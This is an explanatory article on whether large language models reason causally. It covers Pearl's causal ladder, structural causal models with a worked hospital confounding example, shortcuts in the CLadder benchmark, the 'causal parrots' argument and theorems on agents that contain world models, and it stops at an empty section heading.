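# Causal reasoning in large language models, and why their internals make it hard to confirm

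## Causal reasoning, language models and the rival explanations of a right answer

Causal reasoning is reasoning about what makes what happen. People use it to predict what an action will change, or to work out how things would have gone if they had acted differently. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it about causes and effects. They now answer many causal questions correctly. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models regularly score above 90% on CLadder, a widely used test of formal causal reasoning. The paper also argues that these scores are poor evidence of causal reasoning, because a model can reach the right answers by other means.

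The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the modern mathematics of causal reasoning. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) wrote that machine learning relied almost entirely on statistics, and that machines would need causal models to reach human-level intelligence. He wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer a question about an intervention it had not encountered before, such as a ban on cigarettes. Chat assistants now discuss the effects of a cigarette ban at length, so the dispute has moved from whether a machine can answer to how it gets the answer.

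### A worked case: treatment and recovery

Take 1,000 patients with the same illness, half of them severe cases and half mild. Doctors treat a severe patient with probability 0.8 and a mild one with probability 0.2. A severe patient recovers with probability 0.5 if treated and 0.4 if untreated. For a mild patient the figures are 0.9 and 0.8. The treatment therefore adds ten percentage points in both groups. The hospital's records will look roughly like this:

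| | Treated | of whom recovered | Untreated | of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

The treatment helps patients, but the bottom row alone makes it look harmful because four in five of the treated patients are severe cases, and severe cases recover less often whatever treatment they receive. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of two variables (here treatment and recovery) that makes them vary together even where neither affects the other.

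If the hospital treated everyone, 250 of the 500 severe patients and 450 of the 500 mild ones would recover, or 70% overall. If it treated no one, 200 and 400 would recover, or 60%. Treating everyone would therefore raise the recovery rate by ten percentage points, even though treated patients in the records have a recovery rate fourteen points lower than untreated ones.

The standard way to write down such a situation is a structural causal model (SCM), a set of variables in which an equation computes each one from its direct causes and a noise term. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) gives the general form as

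$$X_i := f_i(PA(X_i), U_i)$$

where $PA(X_i)$ are the direct causes, or "parents", of $X_i$, and $U_i$ stands for everything else that bears on it. The sign := matters. An ordinary equation reads equally well in both directions, while this one assigns a value to the left side from the right. Pearl remarks that until a few decades ago scientists had no mathematical way to write that mud does not cause rain, and the one-way sign is what supplies it.

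For the hospital, let $S=1$ mean severe, $T=1$ treated and $Y=1$ recovered, and let each noise term be a random number between 0 and 1. Three lines then reproduce every figure above:

- $S := 1$ if $U_S < 0.5$, otherwise 0
- $T := 1$ if $U_T < 0.2 + 0.6S$, otherwise 0
- $Y := 1$ if $U_Y < 0.8 - 0.4S + 0.1T$, otherwise 0

An intervention, written $do(T=1)$, sets a variable from outside. Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, define it as removing the variable's own equation and fixing its value. Here the second line goes, $T := 1$ takes its place, and the other two lines stay as they were. Severity still affects recovery, but it no longer affects who gets the treatment. The difference between seeing and doing then comes down to a difference in weights:

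$$P(Y \mid T) = \sum_s P(Y \mid T, s)\,P(s \mid T) \qquad P(Y \mid do(T)) = \sum_s P(Y \mid T, s)\,P(s)$$

The left formula weights the severe and mild groups by their shares among the treated and gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.58. The right formula weights them by their shares among all patients and gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70.

The right-hand formula holds only if severity is the sole common cause of treatment and recovery, and Pearl points out that in a three-variable case like this one, the data cannot be used to test that assumption. The table would look no different if richer patients got more treatment and also recovered better for other reasons, so justifying the calculation requires knowledge from outside the table.

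### The causal ladder, and a question about one patient

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which writers on the subject usually picture as a ladder.

| Level | Notation | Question about the hospital | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | $P(Y{=}1 \mid T{=}1)$ | How often do treated patients recover? | 58% |
| Intervention | $P(Y{=}1 \mid do(T{=}1))$ | How often would patients recover if everyone had the treatment? | 70% |
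| Counterfactual | $P(Y_{T=0}{=}1 \mid S{=}1, T{=}1, Y{=}1)$ | A severe patient had the treatment and recovered. Would she have recovered without it? | 80% likely, given the three equations |

He claimed, and later theorists proved, that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Records alone are not enough to determine what a policy would do. Even a perfect trial cannot show what would have happened to a particular patient if she had not taken the drug, because nobody can rerun her illness without it.

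A simpler model shows how a counterfactual works. Suppose $Y := 2X + U$, and in one observed case $X = 1$ and $Y = 5$. What would $Y$ have been if $X$ had been 0?

1. Use the observation to recover the noise in this case: 5 = 2 × 1 + U, so U = 3.
2. Replace the value of $X$ with 0 and leave U alone, since U belongs to this case and does not depend on $X$.
3. Compute the result: Y = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

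This differs from an intervention because of the observation in the first step. Someone who knows only the equation and sets $X$ to 0 gets $Y = U$, with $U$ unknown, while someone who has also seen the case knows that $U = 3$ and so gets $Y = 3$.

The same steps give the 80% in the table. A severe patient who recovered under treatment must have had a noise value $U_Y$ below 0.5. To recover without treatment, she would have needed a value below 0.4, and four-fifths of the range from 0 to 0.5 lies below 0.4. The 80% depends on the exact form of the equations, and other equations could match all the hospital's percentages and still give a different answer for her. This is why questions at the top of the ladder require a full SCM.

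### What human-level reasoning seems to need

The reasoner in the hospital example is given the equations, which rarely happens in real life. Accounts of human-level reasoning usually require more than the ability to calculate with a finished model. Six abilities come up often in these accounts.

- Recalling known causes. It sounds like the least of them, but most human causal knowledge works this way. *What Is Causal Cognition?* notes that the more elaborate a person's account of a mechanism is, the more of it that person has probably learned from others.
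- Inferring causal structure from data, including structure that nobody has described before. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, compared children with the AI models of that time on discovering new tools and new causal structures, and concluded that machines may need more than text and images at scale. A classic demonstration in children is the blicket detector, a machine that switches on for some objects and not for others. As *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* recounts, children of two to four, with no instruction, revise their idea of how it works when a new object unexpectedly sets it off.
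- Predicting the result of an intervention, which is the middle rung of Pearl's ladder and the one that any decision depends on.
- Answering counterfactuals. Pearl calls them the building blocks of scientific thinking and of legal and moral reasoning. A civil court, for instance, asks whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's action.
- Choosing informative experiments. A passive learner takes the data as they come, while a child pokes at things. By the age of four, according to *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society*, children can experiment actively to work out causal structure.
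- Carrying a mechanism over to new conditions. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, asked for machines that build causal models to support explanation and that generalise quickly to new tasks. Pearl argues that coping with changed conditions takes a causal model too, since associations do not reveal which mechanism has changed.

The hospital example shows what Pearl means by changed conditions. Suppose the doctors reverse their policy and treat mild patients with probability 0.8 and severe ones with probability 0.2. Treated patients now recover 82% of the time and untreated ones 48%. A system that had learned the old association, in which treated patients do worse, would now be wrong by a wide margin, but one that had learned the recovery equation would need no change, because the treatment still adds ten percentage points in each group.

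Researchers dispute whether human-level reasoning requires all this. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held in 1991 that intelligence needs only perception and action, and that internal models of the world just make it easier to achieve. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, start from a similar puzzle: researchers have built agents that adapt to many environments and tasks without being given an explicit causal model. Other critics doubt that causal reasoning would be enough, as in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020). Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, counts twenty-three separate constraints on general intelligence and argues that progress on one does not carry over to the rest. He contrasts this with the computer scientist Richard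 Sutton's "bitter lesson" that raw computation has driven progress in AI more reliably than structure built in by hand.

Part of this disagreement depends on the word "explicit". A system may have a causal model that engineers did not build into it, because training could have produced one. Richens and Everitt prove that in certain decision tasks, an agent that adapts well enough to enough changes must have learned a causal model. The argument about what intelligence requires therefore also raises the question of what is inside the system.

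### What happens inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In its main phase of training, it receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. Developers usually then train the model further on good answers or by rewarding correct ones.

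The objective of next-token prediction makes no reference to causes. A model can lower its error by storing that "cancer" tends to follow "smoking causes", or by acquiring a general procedure for working out effects from a description. The objective favours whichever predicts better. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system trained only on observational data cannot get beyond association. That claim depends on what counts as observational when the data are texts written by people who ran experiments.

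Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position the network holds a vector, a list of numbers, which researchers call an internal state or activation. The vectors form a running record known as the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update at layer $\ell$, with some technical detail left out, as

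$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both read from the stream and add their result to it, so the final state is the sum of the original input vectors and everything that the layers have contributed along the way. If the prompt describes the hospital and ends with a question, the figures for severe and mild patients enter at different positions, and attention has to bring information about them to the position where the answer comes out.

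Researchers often study these states with probes and activation patching. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a patient in the prompt has a severe case, from a network's internal states. In activation patching, researchers copy an internal state from one run of the network into another and observe how the output changes.

### Two meanings of "causal"

Patching is a causal experiment, which makes the vocabulary confusing. Zhijing Jin, who works on language models and causal inference, distinguished two kinds of research in an interview with Filan (*Zhijing Jin on LLMs, Causality, and Multi-Agent Systems*). In one, researchers study whether a model understands causes in the world, including the consequences of its own actions. In the other, they use causal methods on the model to find out which neurons or training procedures produce its behaviour.

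Jin explained the second strand with an analogy from neuroscience. A scientist who observes which brain regions are active during a task learns only a correlation. Evidence about causes has usually come from patients who lost an ability when brain damage stopped a region from working. Researchers who study language models have it easier, since they can set any neuron to any value and rerun the model as often as they like.

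An experiment can establish a causal fact about a model even when the model does not reason causally. If a researcher patches a state in a model that answers questions about hospitals, and the answer flips from yes to no, the experiment shows that the state affects the answer, which is a causal finding about the model. But the state might hold only the result of comparing two percentages in the prompt. In that case the researcher has good causal evidence that the model is not reasoning causally about the treatment.

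### Three ways to a right answer

A model that answers a causal question correctly may have inferred the answer from the case it was given. It may instead have recalled the answer from associations learned in training. Or it may have used a shortcut, a pattern in the test that yields right answers without the reasoning the test is meant to measure.

Recall can explain many right answers. Jin contrasts the question "Does smoking cause cancer?", which a model can answer from the literature it has read, with a task in which the model must work out which correlations between unnamed variables are causal. Many models of the time did little better than chance on the second task. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that training gives a model a vast store of commonsense causal knowledge in the form of linguistic associations, which is often enough to mimic human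 causal reasoning. Standard test questions present the causal structure in familiar words, so inference and word association produce the same score, as Yu and Zhou observe.

Recall here means giving a stored answer instead of working through the case at hand. People do this constantly, and it is not a fault. Recall and inference are not always easy to separate. A student who remembers the weighting formula and applies it correctly to new figures is reasoning, even though the formula comes from memory.

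Shortcuts are harder to spot, because they need no knowledge of the subject. Clarke and colleagues found one in CLadder, whose questions are generated from templates by a computer program. Many of its questions about treatment effects give the probability of an outcome without the cause, then the probability with it, and ask whether an intervention will make the outcome more likely. Comparing those two numbers, and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", gives the right answer almost every time. Some of these questions contain as many as seven probabilities, but the shortcut uses only the first two. Across all of CLadder's question types, a random forest (a simple classifier built from decision trees) reached 87% accuracy using only superficial features of the text.

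The hospital example shows what is needed to tell the three explanations apart. One version of the question could give the recovery figures for each group and the overall rates of 58% and 72%, then ask whether treating everyone would raise recovery. A second version could swap the treated and untreated figures within each group, so that the treatment now lowers recovery by ten points. The overall rates would then be 48% for treated patients and 82% for untreated ones.

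| Way of answering | Original version (treatment helps) | Swapped version (treatment harms) |
|---|---|---|
| Inference: weight each group by its share of all patients | Yes, correct | No, correct |
| Recall: medical treatments usually help | Yes, correct | Yes, wrong |
| Shortcut: compare the two overall rates | No, wrong | No, correct |

A right answer to the original version rules out the shortcut but not recall, while a right answer to the swapped version rules out recall but not the shortcut. Passing both rules out these two explanations, but others are easy to invent. For example, a model could look only at the severe patients, see that 0.5 is more than 0.4 (or less, in the swapped version), and answer accordingly. That rule passes both versions without weighing one group against the other, and only a case where the treatment helps severe patients and harms mild ones would expose it.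 Each further variation the model passes makes inference more likely, but the list of possible shortcuts has no obvious end. A model may also infer on some questions and recall on others.

A complete list of a model's parameters and internal states does not describe the algorithm it uses to reach an answer. When developers publish the parameters, anyone can download them and record every internal state while the model answers, though outsiders cannot do even this for many commercial models. But as Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how a model learns, not what it learns. No programmer wrote a line of code that weights the severe and mild groups, so nobody can check for that step by reading the code.

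The numbers also have no labels to show what they represent. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated ideas, a property researchers call polysemanticity. One proposed reason is superposition, in which networks store more features than their vectors have dimensions by letting the features overlap. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Nothing in the design of the residual stream singles out its individual coordinates, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the parameters to match, and have a network that does the same thing with different numbers in every state.

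If a model did compute 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 on its way to an answer, the result might not be in any one place where someone reading the file could find it. It might lie along a direction across thousands of coordinates, mixed with information about grammar and hospitals. A researcher has to guess what such a computation would look like inside the model, then find a way to test the guess.

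## What theory says about learning causes from text

One line of theory suggests that training on text could not teach a language model causal reasoning, because passively collected data are not enough to answer most causal questions. A newer line uses a system's performance to work out what it must have learned.

### Data from one level leave the next one open

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves Pearl's claim about the levels of the ladder. The result, called the causal hierarchy theorem, is roughly that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher one.

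For a given SCM, the lower level settles the higher one if every other SCM over the same variables that gives the same lower-level probabilities also gives the same higher-level ones. The theorem states that this condition fails for almost all SCMs. "Almost all" has a technical meaning here, which is that exceptions exist but a model with randomly chosen parameters has zero probability of being one. One exception is a lamp that is always on when its switch is up and always off when it is down. In experiments, the lamp is on 100% of the time with the switch set up and 0% of the time with it set down, so all SCMs that match these results agree on what the lamp would have done a minute ago with the switch the other way. If a loose wire makes the lamp unreliable, SCMs that match the experimental results can disagree about this.

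Without assumptions about what causes what, the hospital's treatment and recovery figures cannot show whether the treatment helps or harms. Of 1,000 patients, 500 had the treatment, and 290 of them recovered. Nobody knows how the other 500 would have fared with it. If all of them would have recovered, treating everyone would produce 790 recoveries, and if none of them would have, 290. Of the 500 untreated patients, 360 recovered, so by the same reasoning treating no one would produce between 360 and 860 recoveries. The treatment's effect on the recovery rate could therefore be anything from a loss of 57 percentage points to a gain of 43.

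That range narrows to a single figure of ten only if we assume that severity was the sole confounder. More patients in the same proportions would not narrow the range, and Bareinboim and colleagues note that more computing time would not help either. They cite the adage "no causes in, no causes out" from the philosophy of science.

### Two coins that no experiment can tell apart

The gap between interventions and counterfactuals is harder to picture, since an experiment seems conclusive. Let $X$ and $U$ be independent fair coins, each landing 0 or 1. In one model $Y := U$, and in the other $Y := X \text{ xor } U$, where xor gives 1 if the two coins differ and 0 if they match.

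| | $Y := U$ | $Y := X \text{ xor } U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of the four combinations of $X$ and $Y$ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| $P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}0))$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}1))$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $P(X{=}1 \mid do(Y{=}0))$ and $P(X{=}1 \mid do(Y{=}1))$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After observing $X=0$, $Y=0$: what would $Y$ have been had $X$ been 1? | 0 | 1 |

The last row follows from the three steps for a counterfactual. If we observe $X=0$ and $Y=0$, then $U=0$ in both models. We next set $X$ to 1 and keep $U$ at 0. In the first column, $Y$ equals $U$, so it stays 0. In the second, $Y$ is 1 xor 0, which is 1.

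For example, $X$ could be a drug and $Y$ recovery. In one world, the drug has no effect on anyone. In the other, it changes every patient's outcome, so that half recover because of it and half fail to recover because of it. In both worlds, a randomised trial of any size finds a 50% recovery rate with and without the drug.

If $U$ were a gene and someone learned to measure it, a trial that split the patients by gene would distinguish the two worlds almost immediately. The theorem holds for a fixed set of variables, and adding a variable can make new questions answerable, which matters for learning causes from text.

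### Pearl's argument about prediction

In 2018 Pearl used the ladder of causation to argue that systems trained to predict cannot go beyond the level of association.

1. Answering a question about an intervention takes information from the interventional level or above.
2. Machine learning systems improve by adjusting their parameters to optimise some property of the data they receive.
3. It makes no difference which property they optimise, so long as the objective makes no reference to the world outside the data.
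4. Such systems therefore have only associations to work with, and cannot reason about actions, experiments or explanations.

The hierarchy theorem now supports step 1. Step 3 is a reply to researchers who disliked having deep learning classed with curve-fitting and objected that they try to avoid overfitting, not to maximise fit. Pearl replied that the choice of objective cannot matter, and the coin example shows why. Both models produce the same data, so any score computed from the data alone is the same for both.

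Assumptions can supply causal information that data alone cannot. Pearl describes algorithms that start from mild assumptions about how causes show up in statistics and discard the causal models that do not fit. Sometimes few enough models remain to answer a causal question. A network whose design happened to favour the right sort of explanation might benefit in a similar way. But the causal information would then come from the design, and someone would have to show that the design is right.

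Step 2 has held up less well. Bareinboim and colleagues' own table of the ladder puts reinforcement learning, where a system acts and receives rewards for the results, at the level of intervention. Developers now train language models partly in this way, and a model that edits a program and runs it again is running an experiment. But these experiments mostly test software and whatever grades the model's answers, so they give the model no direct evidence about drugs.

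The biggest gap in the argument is its use of the word "data". A language model's data are sentences, rather than patients as in a system that reads hospital records, and some of those sentences describe experiments. The sentence "We randomly assigned 500 patients to the treatment, and 350 of them recovered" gives an estimate of $P(Y \mid do(T))$, even though the model receives it passively, like any other text. The statistics of text are level-one facts about text, so by the hierarchy theorem they do not determine what would happen to the text if somebody intervened on its writers. But the theorem does not prevent a reader from learning about the hospital, which is a different system that the text describes.

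This reply defeats the proof that models cannot learn causes from text, but it gives little reason to think that they do. Text contains mistakes, and a model that predicts text well learns those too. A model might also store the fact that 350 patients recovered without learning how to predict the result of a trial nobody has run, and Pearl's original objection was about interventions a system had not encountered before. Experiments are needed to find out whether a network can learn a usable method from descriptions of interventions, and researchers have run some on small models.

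### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) call the passive reading of causal facts a loophole in the hierarchy theorem, but they are not much impressed by models that rely on it. Their title, *Causal Parrots*, plays on "stochastic parrots", an earlier label for systems that string words together by probability. A causal parrot recites causal facts from its training text.

Zečević and colleagues use altitude and temperature as their running example. Someone can learn that altitude affects temperature by recording both in many towns and mountain ranges and running a causal discovery algorithm on the measurements, or by reading it in Wikipedia. The causal claim is the same either way, but they call only the first "understanding" and the second "knowing".

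To make the loophole precise, they define a meta-SCM. Let $M_1$ be a causal model of some part of the world, and $M_2$ another causal model. $M_2$ is meta with respect to $M_1$ if we can answer interventional questions about $M_1$ from the observational probabilities of $M_2$. In the hospital example, $M_1$ would be the three equations, and $M_2$ might be the process by which researchers write and publish reports of trials.

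"Causal Parrots" uses an example about chocolate. Countries that eat more of it have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79, presumably because wealth raises both. In a simplified version, a fair coin determines whether a country is wealthy. A wealthy country eats a lot of chocolate if a second fair coin lands heads, and has many laureates if a third does. Countries that aren't wealthy have neither. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, but half of the chocolate-eating ones do. The meta-SCM has a single variable $W$, whose value is the causal diagram, with arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to laureates. Observing $W$ shows that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates, so making a country eat chocolate would leave its chance of having many laureates at one quarter. An observation of $W$ can therefore help answer a question about an intervention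 on chocolate.

Zečević and colleagues admit that the example may seem artificial. The definition is also very broad, since any reliable textbook is part of some meta-SCM. The definition describes what a reader could learn from a body of text, but doesn't establish whether a given reader has learned it.

Their conjecture is that a language model answers a causal question correctly exactly when doing so minimises its training error. They take this to mean that the fact was in the training data and the model learned to associate it with the question. Proving the conjecture would require identifying the meta-SCM behind the training text and showing that the causal facts are the lowest-error answers. They consider both tasks infeasible, or close to it. They tested only the remaining part, whether models do give such facts as answers.

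If the conjecture is right, models should do well on causal facts that many texts state, repeat popular errors as readily as truths, and do poorly when no stored fact fits the question. Small changes in wording should also affect their answers, since the association starts from the words. Results for the models of the time mostly fit these predictions. On 20 questions of the type "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 scored 45%, Luminous 50% and OPT 20%. Rephrasing a question could change the causal diagram that GPT-3's answers implied.

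Zečević and colleagues also built a pure lookup system. They took 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and judged each new pair by the most similar stored sentence. The system did about as well as asking GPT-3 directly. It got "smoking causes cancer" right in all five wordings because the database contains that pair. Retrieval alone can therefore roughly match GPT-3's performance, though this does not show that GPT-3 worked by retrieval.

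GPT-4's results fit this account less well. It correctly answered all 20 chain questions and all six questions about invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. For the chain questions, Zečević and colleagues suggest, as speculation, that GPT-4's training data may have included an earlier version of their paper. The Quab answers are harder to explain by stored facts, because ordinary text doesn't state what a Quab causes. But those questions need only one short rule about chains, which a model could also have memorised.

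Right answers about cases nobody has written about are evidence against the conjecture if a "causal fact" is a particular statement, such as that altitude affects temperature. But the term could also cover the general rules of causal inference, which textbooks print in full. In that case, anyone who applies a remembered weighting formula to new figures is a parrot, including students and most statisticians. Zečević and colleagues lean towards this wider meaning when they discuss fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task. They hold that fine-tuning leaves the conjecture intact, because the correlations now come from the new examples. On that reading, it is hard to think of a right answer that would refute the conjecture.

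Outputs alone therefore cannot show whether a model has learned causes or is reciting them. An appendix to the paper makes a similar point. If knowing and understanding are not clearly distinct, the models count as causal because they know, and no one could tell the difference from their outputs alone. The appendix adds that the question is unresolved for humans too. Researchers can test the narrower distinction between recall and inference by altering questions, and the claim that models reach only shallow causal reasoning is based on such tests.

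Scepticism has persisted even as models have improved since then. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, argue that language models fundamentally work by association, and that words like "because" and "therefore" are high-probability tokens rather than steps of inference. In their view, getting a model to write out its reasoning, or rewarding it for right answers, changes its text but not its mechanism. They conclude that a language model has no mechanism that implements any of the tools of causal inference they examine, including the declared causal diagram and the do operator.

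They concede that researchers have found structure inside these models, including states that resemble world models and signs of planning ahead. But they still argue that the training objective neither requires nor guarantees causal meaning, and that there is no place to check for it in whatever structure emerges. Their paper proposes a record-keeping format for AI agents and reports no experiment on this point. They seem right about the guarantee, since a model can have low prediction error without having learned anything causal. The absence of a component labelled do(x) is weaker evidence, because nobody has found one in a brain either. What training requires depends on how much the system has to be able to do, as well as on the objective.

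### From robust decisions to a causal model

Richens and Everitt's theorem comes closer than the good regulator theorem of 1970 to showing that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it. Engineers have long quoted the older theorem for this claim, but Richens and Everitt point out that it proves much less and that a trivial rule can satisfy it.

In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent observes some of the variables in its environment, makes a single decision, and receives a score, called its utility. Its decision affects the score but not the environment, as when a doctor gives a prognosis. Someone then changes the environment through what they call local interventions: setting a variable to a fixed value, shifting it by a constant, flipping yes to no, or doing one of these with some probability. The agent learns which change has occurred and must decide without retraining.

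Regret is the amount by which the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible. The condition is that regret stays within some limit $\delta$ after every such change $\sigma$:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

Here $\pi_\sigma$ is the rule the agent follows after the change and $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best rule. If $\delta$ is zero, an outsider who sees only the agent's decisions can reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities for all the variables that influence the score, including ones the agent never observes. If $\delta$ is small, the outsider gets an approximation in which the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$ and some weak causal links may be missing.

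The proof finds the points at which an optimal agent changes its decision. In the hospital example, the agent predicts whether a patient will recover, scoring 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. It is told that an intervention has made the patient's illness severe and withheld the treatment. Her probability of recovery is then 0.4, so an optimal agent predicts that she will not recover. A further intervention that forces recovery with probability $p$ raises her overall chance to $p + 0.4(1-p)$. This reaches one half at $p = 1/6$, where an optimal agent changes its prediction. An outsider who sees the change at 1/6 can solve $p + q(1-p) = 1/2$ for the unknown recovery rate $q$ and get 0.4. Repeating this for the other kinds of patient gives the rest of the recovery equation. An agent with a permitted regret of 0.02 might switch anywhere between a 49% and a 51% chance of recovery,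 which would put the outsider's estimate off by at most a little over one percentage point.

The theorem holds for "almost all" cases, so it has exceptions. For example, a variable that increases the spread of outcomes without changing their average may not affect the decisions. The theorem also requires that the best decision depend on the environment's probabilities. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone who has the causal model can compute good decisions for all these changes, and for any other score that depends on the same variables.

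None of this conflicts with the hierarchy theorem, because the outsider sees decisions made under interventions, which is information from the second level, and the recovered model answers questions only up to that level. An agent that decided perfectly in the coin world where $Y := U$ could make the same decisions in the world where $Y := X \text{ xor } U$, and they would still be perfect, so the outsider could never tell from its behaviour which counterfactuals were true.

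The theorem also does not show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data do not determine the causal model, the agent cannot learn it and therefore cannot adapt so widely. So a language model that coped with every local change to a hospital must have obtained the causal information, for example from reports of trials, its own actions, or assumptions in its design.

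### Goals that take many steps

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions change their environment, as most useful actions do. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe the current one. Action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, and every state is reachable from every other. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of those probabilities.

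The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals in a set order, or a choice between several such sequences. A robot might have to repair a machine in twelve steps or else find an engineer. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the depth, $n$. The regret condition is that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable chance. An outsider can then recover every transition probability from the agent's behaviour, with an error no larger than

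$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time, the formula gives these limits:

| Depth $n$ | Permitted failure $\delta$ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.75, which is no help |
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 501 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The bottom row is surprising because even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent reveals the probabilities to within 0.10, provided that its goals are long enough.

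An outsider can extract the model by offering the agent choices. To estimate the probability that pressing a button lights a lamp, the outsider asks the agent to light it either at most $k$ times in 100 presses or more than $k$ times. The agent's first action must commit it to one of these goals. A competent agent picks the likelier one, so the value of $k$ at which its choice changes is close to 100 times the probability.

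Agents that optimise only the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even the optimal behaviour of such an agent is not enough to usefully bound the transition probabilities. Its choice shows at most which action is more likely to reach the goal immediately, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 lead to the same choice as 0.2 and 0.1. Learning by predicting the next token does not by itself place language models in this category, because the exception concerns the goals a system can achieve, whatever its training objective. A system that produces one token at a time may still complete a task with many stages.

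Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and their errors shrank with depth at about the rate expected from the theorem. Good average performance may therefore be enough in practice, at least in an environment this small.

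The outsider recovers a model of where actions lead, which is less than a full causal model. If a barometer falls and a storm begins in the same time step, an agent can plan around both without knowing whether one causes the other. It would need to know this to cope with someone tampering with the barometer. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, which neither doctors nor language models do.

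### A model that appears nowhere in the system

Both theorems have the form "if the agent is this competent, then its behaviour contains a model". Applying them to a language model requires showing that it is this competent. This is feasible in a small simulated world, because the tester knows the true probabilities and can work out how well the best agent would do. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. A patient record with 20 yes-or-no entries has about a million possible states, and a choice of five treatments brings the number of transition probabilities to more than five trillion. Nobody knows their true values, so a tester can't calculate the language model's regret.

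Richens and Everitt's condition covers every local intervention and every mixture of them, which is an infinite set, but any actual test samples a finite number of cases. A system that had memorised the right decision for each of those cases would pass, and might do badly on the next one. A large random sample can support a claim about average performance on similar cases, but the theorems as proved are about the worst case, and causal questions tend to matter most when circumstances are unlike those seen before. High scores on questions about interventions are evidence for a causal model to the extent that they make good decisions across the full set of interventions likely.

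Even if the breadth were beyond doubt, the proofs would not show how the agent works internally, because they consider only its behaviour. Richens and colleagues say the proofs establish that this behaviour encodes a model, but they do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan. The prognosis agent could be an enormous printed table with one row for each possible intervention. One row reads "severe, untreated, recovery forced with probability 0.16: predict no recovery", and the next has 0.17 and "predict recovery". From many such rows, an outsider can calculate that the recovery rate is close to 0.4, although that figure need not appear anywhere in the table and no part of the table calculates a recovery rate.

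A neural network has far too few parameters to store a separate decision for every case, so one that handles a wide enough range of cases would have to generate its decisions from something more compact, such as the hospital's three equations. This is the best reason to expect a competent network to contain something like a causal model, but it is a plausibility argument. The compact representation could also be a collection of partial rules, or a set of equations in a form that nobody would think to look for. Finding no causal model in a competent network's internal states would not refute either theorem, and neither theorem specifies which layer to search.

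## How models and people score on causal questions

The theorems about competent agents apply to a language model only if it is competent, and the evidence for that is mostly test scores. Causal tests differ in how much information they give the model and how much it has to supply. The hospital example would become a different question in each kind of test.

| Ability | What the model receives | Question about the hospital |
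|---|---|---|
| Knowing cause-effect pairs | The names of two variables | Does severity affect recovery, or the other way round? |
| Formal calculation | The causal diagram and the probabilities | Would treating everyone raise the recovery rate? |
| Causal reading | A passage about one case | Why did this patient get worse? |
| Data analysis | A description and the 1,000 records | How much does the treatment help, and can these records show it? |
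| Experimentation | A choice of tests and their results | Whom should the doctors treat next to find out what works? |

### Known causes and formal calculation

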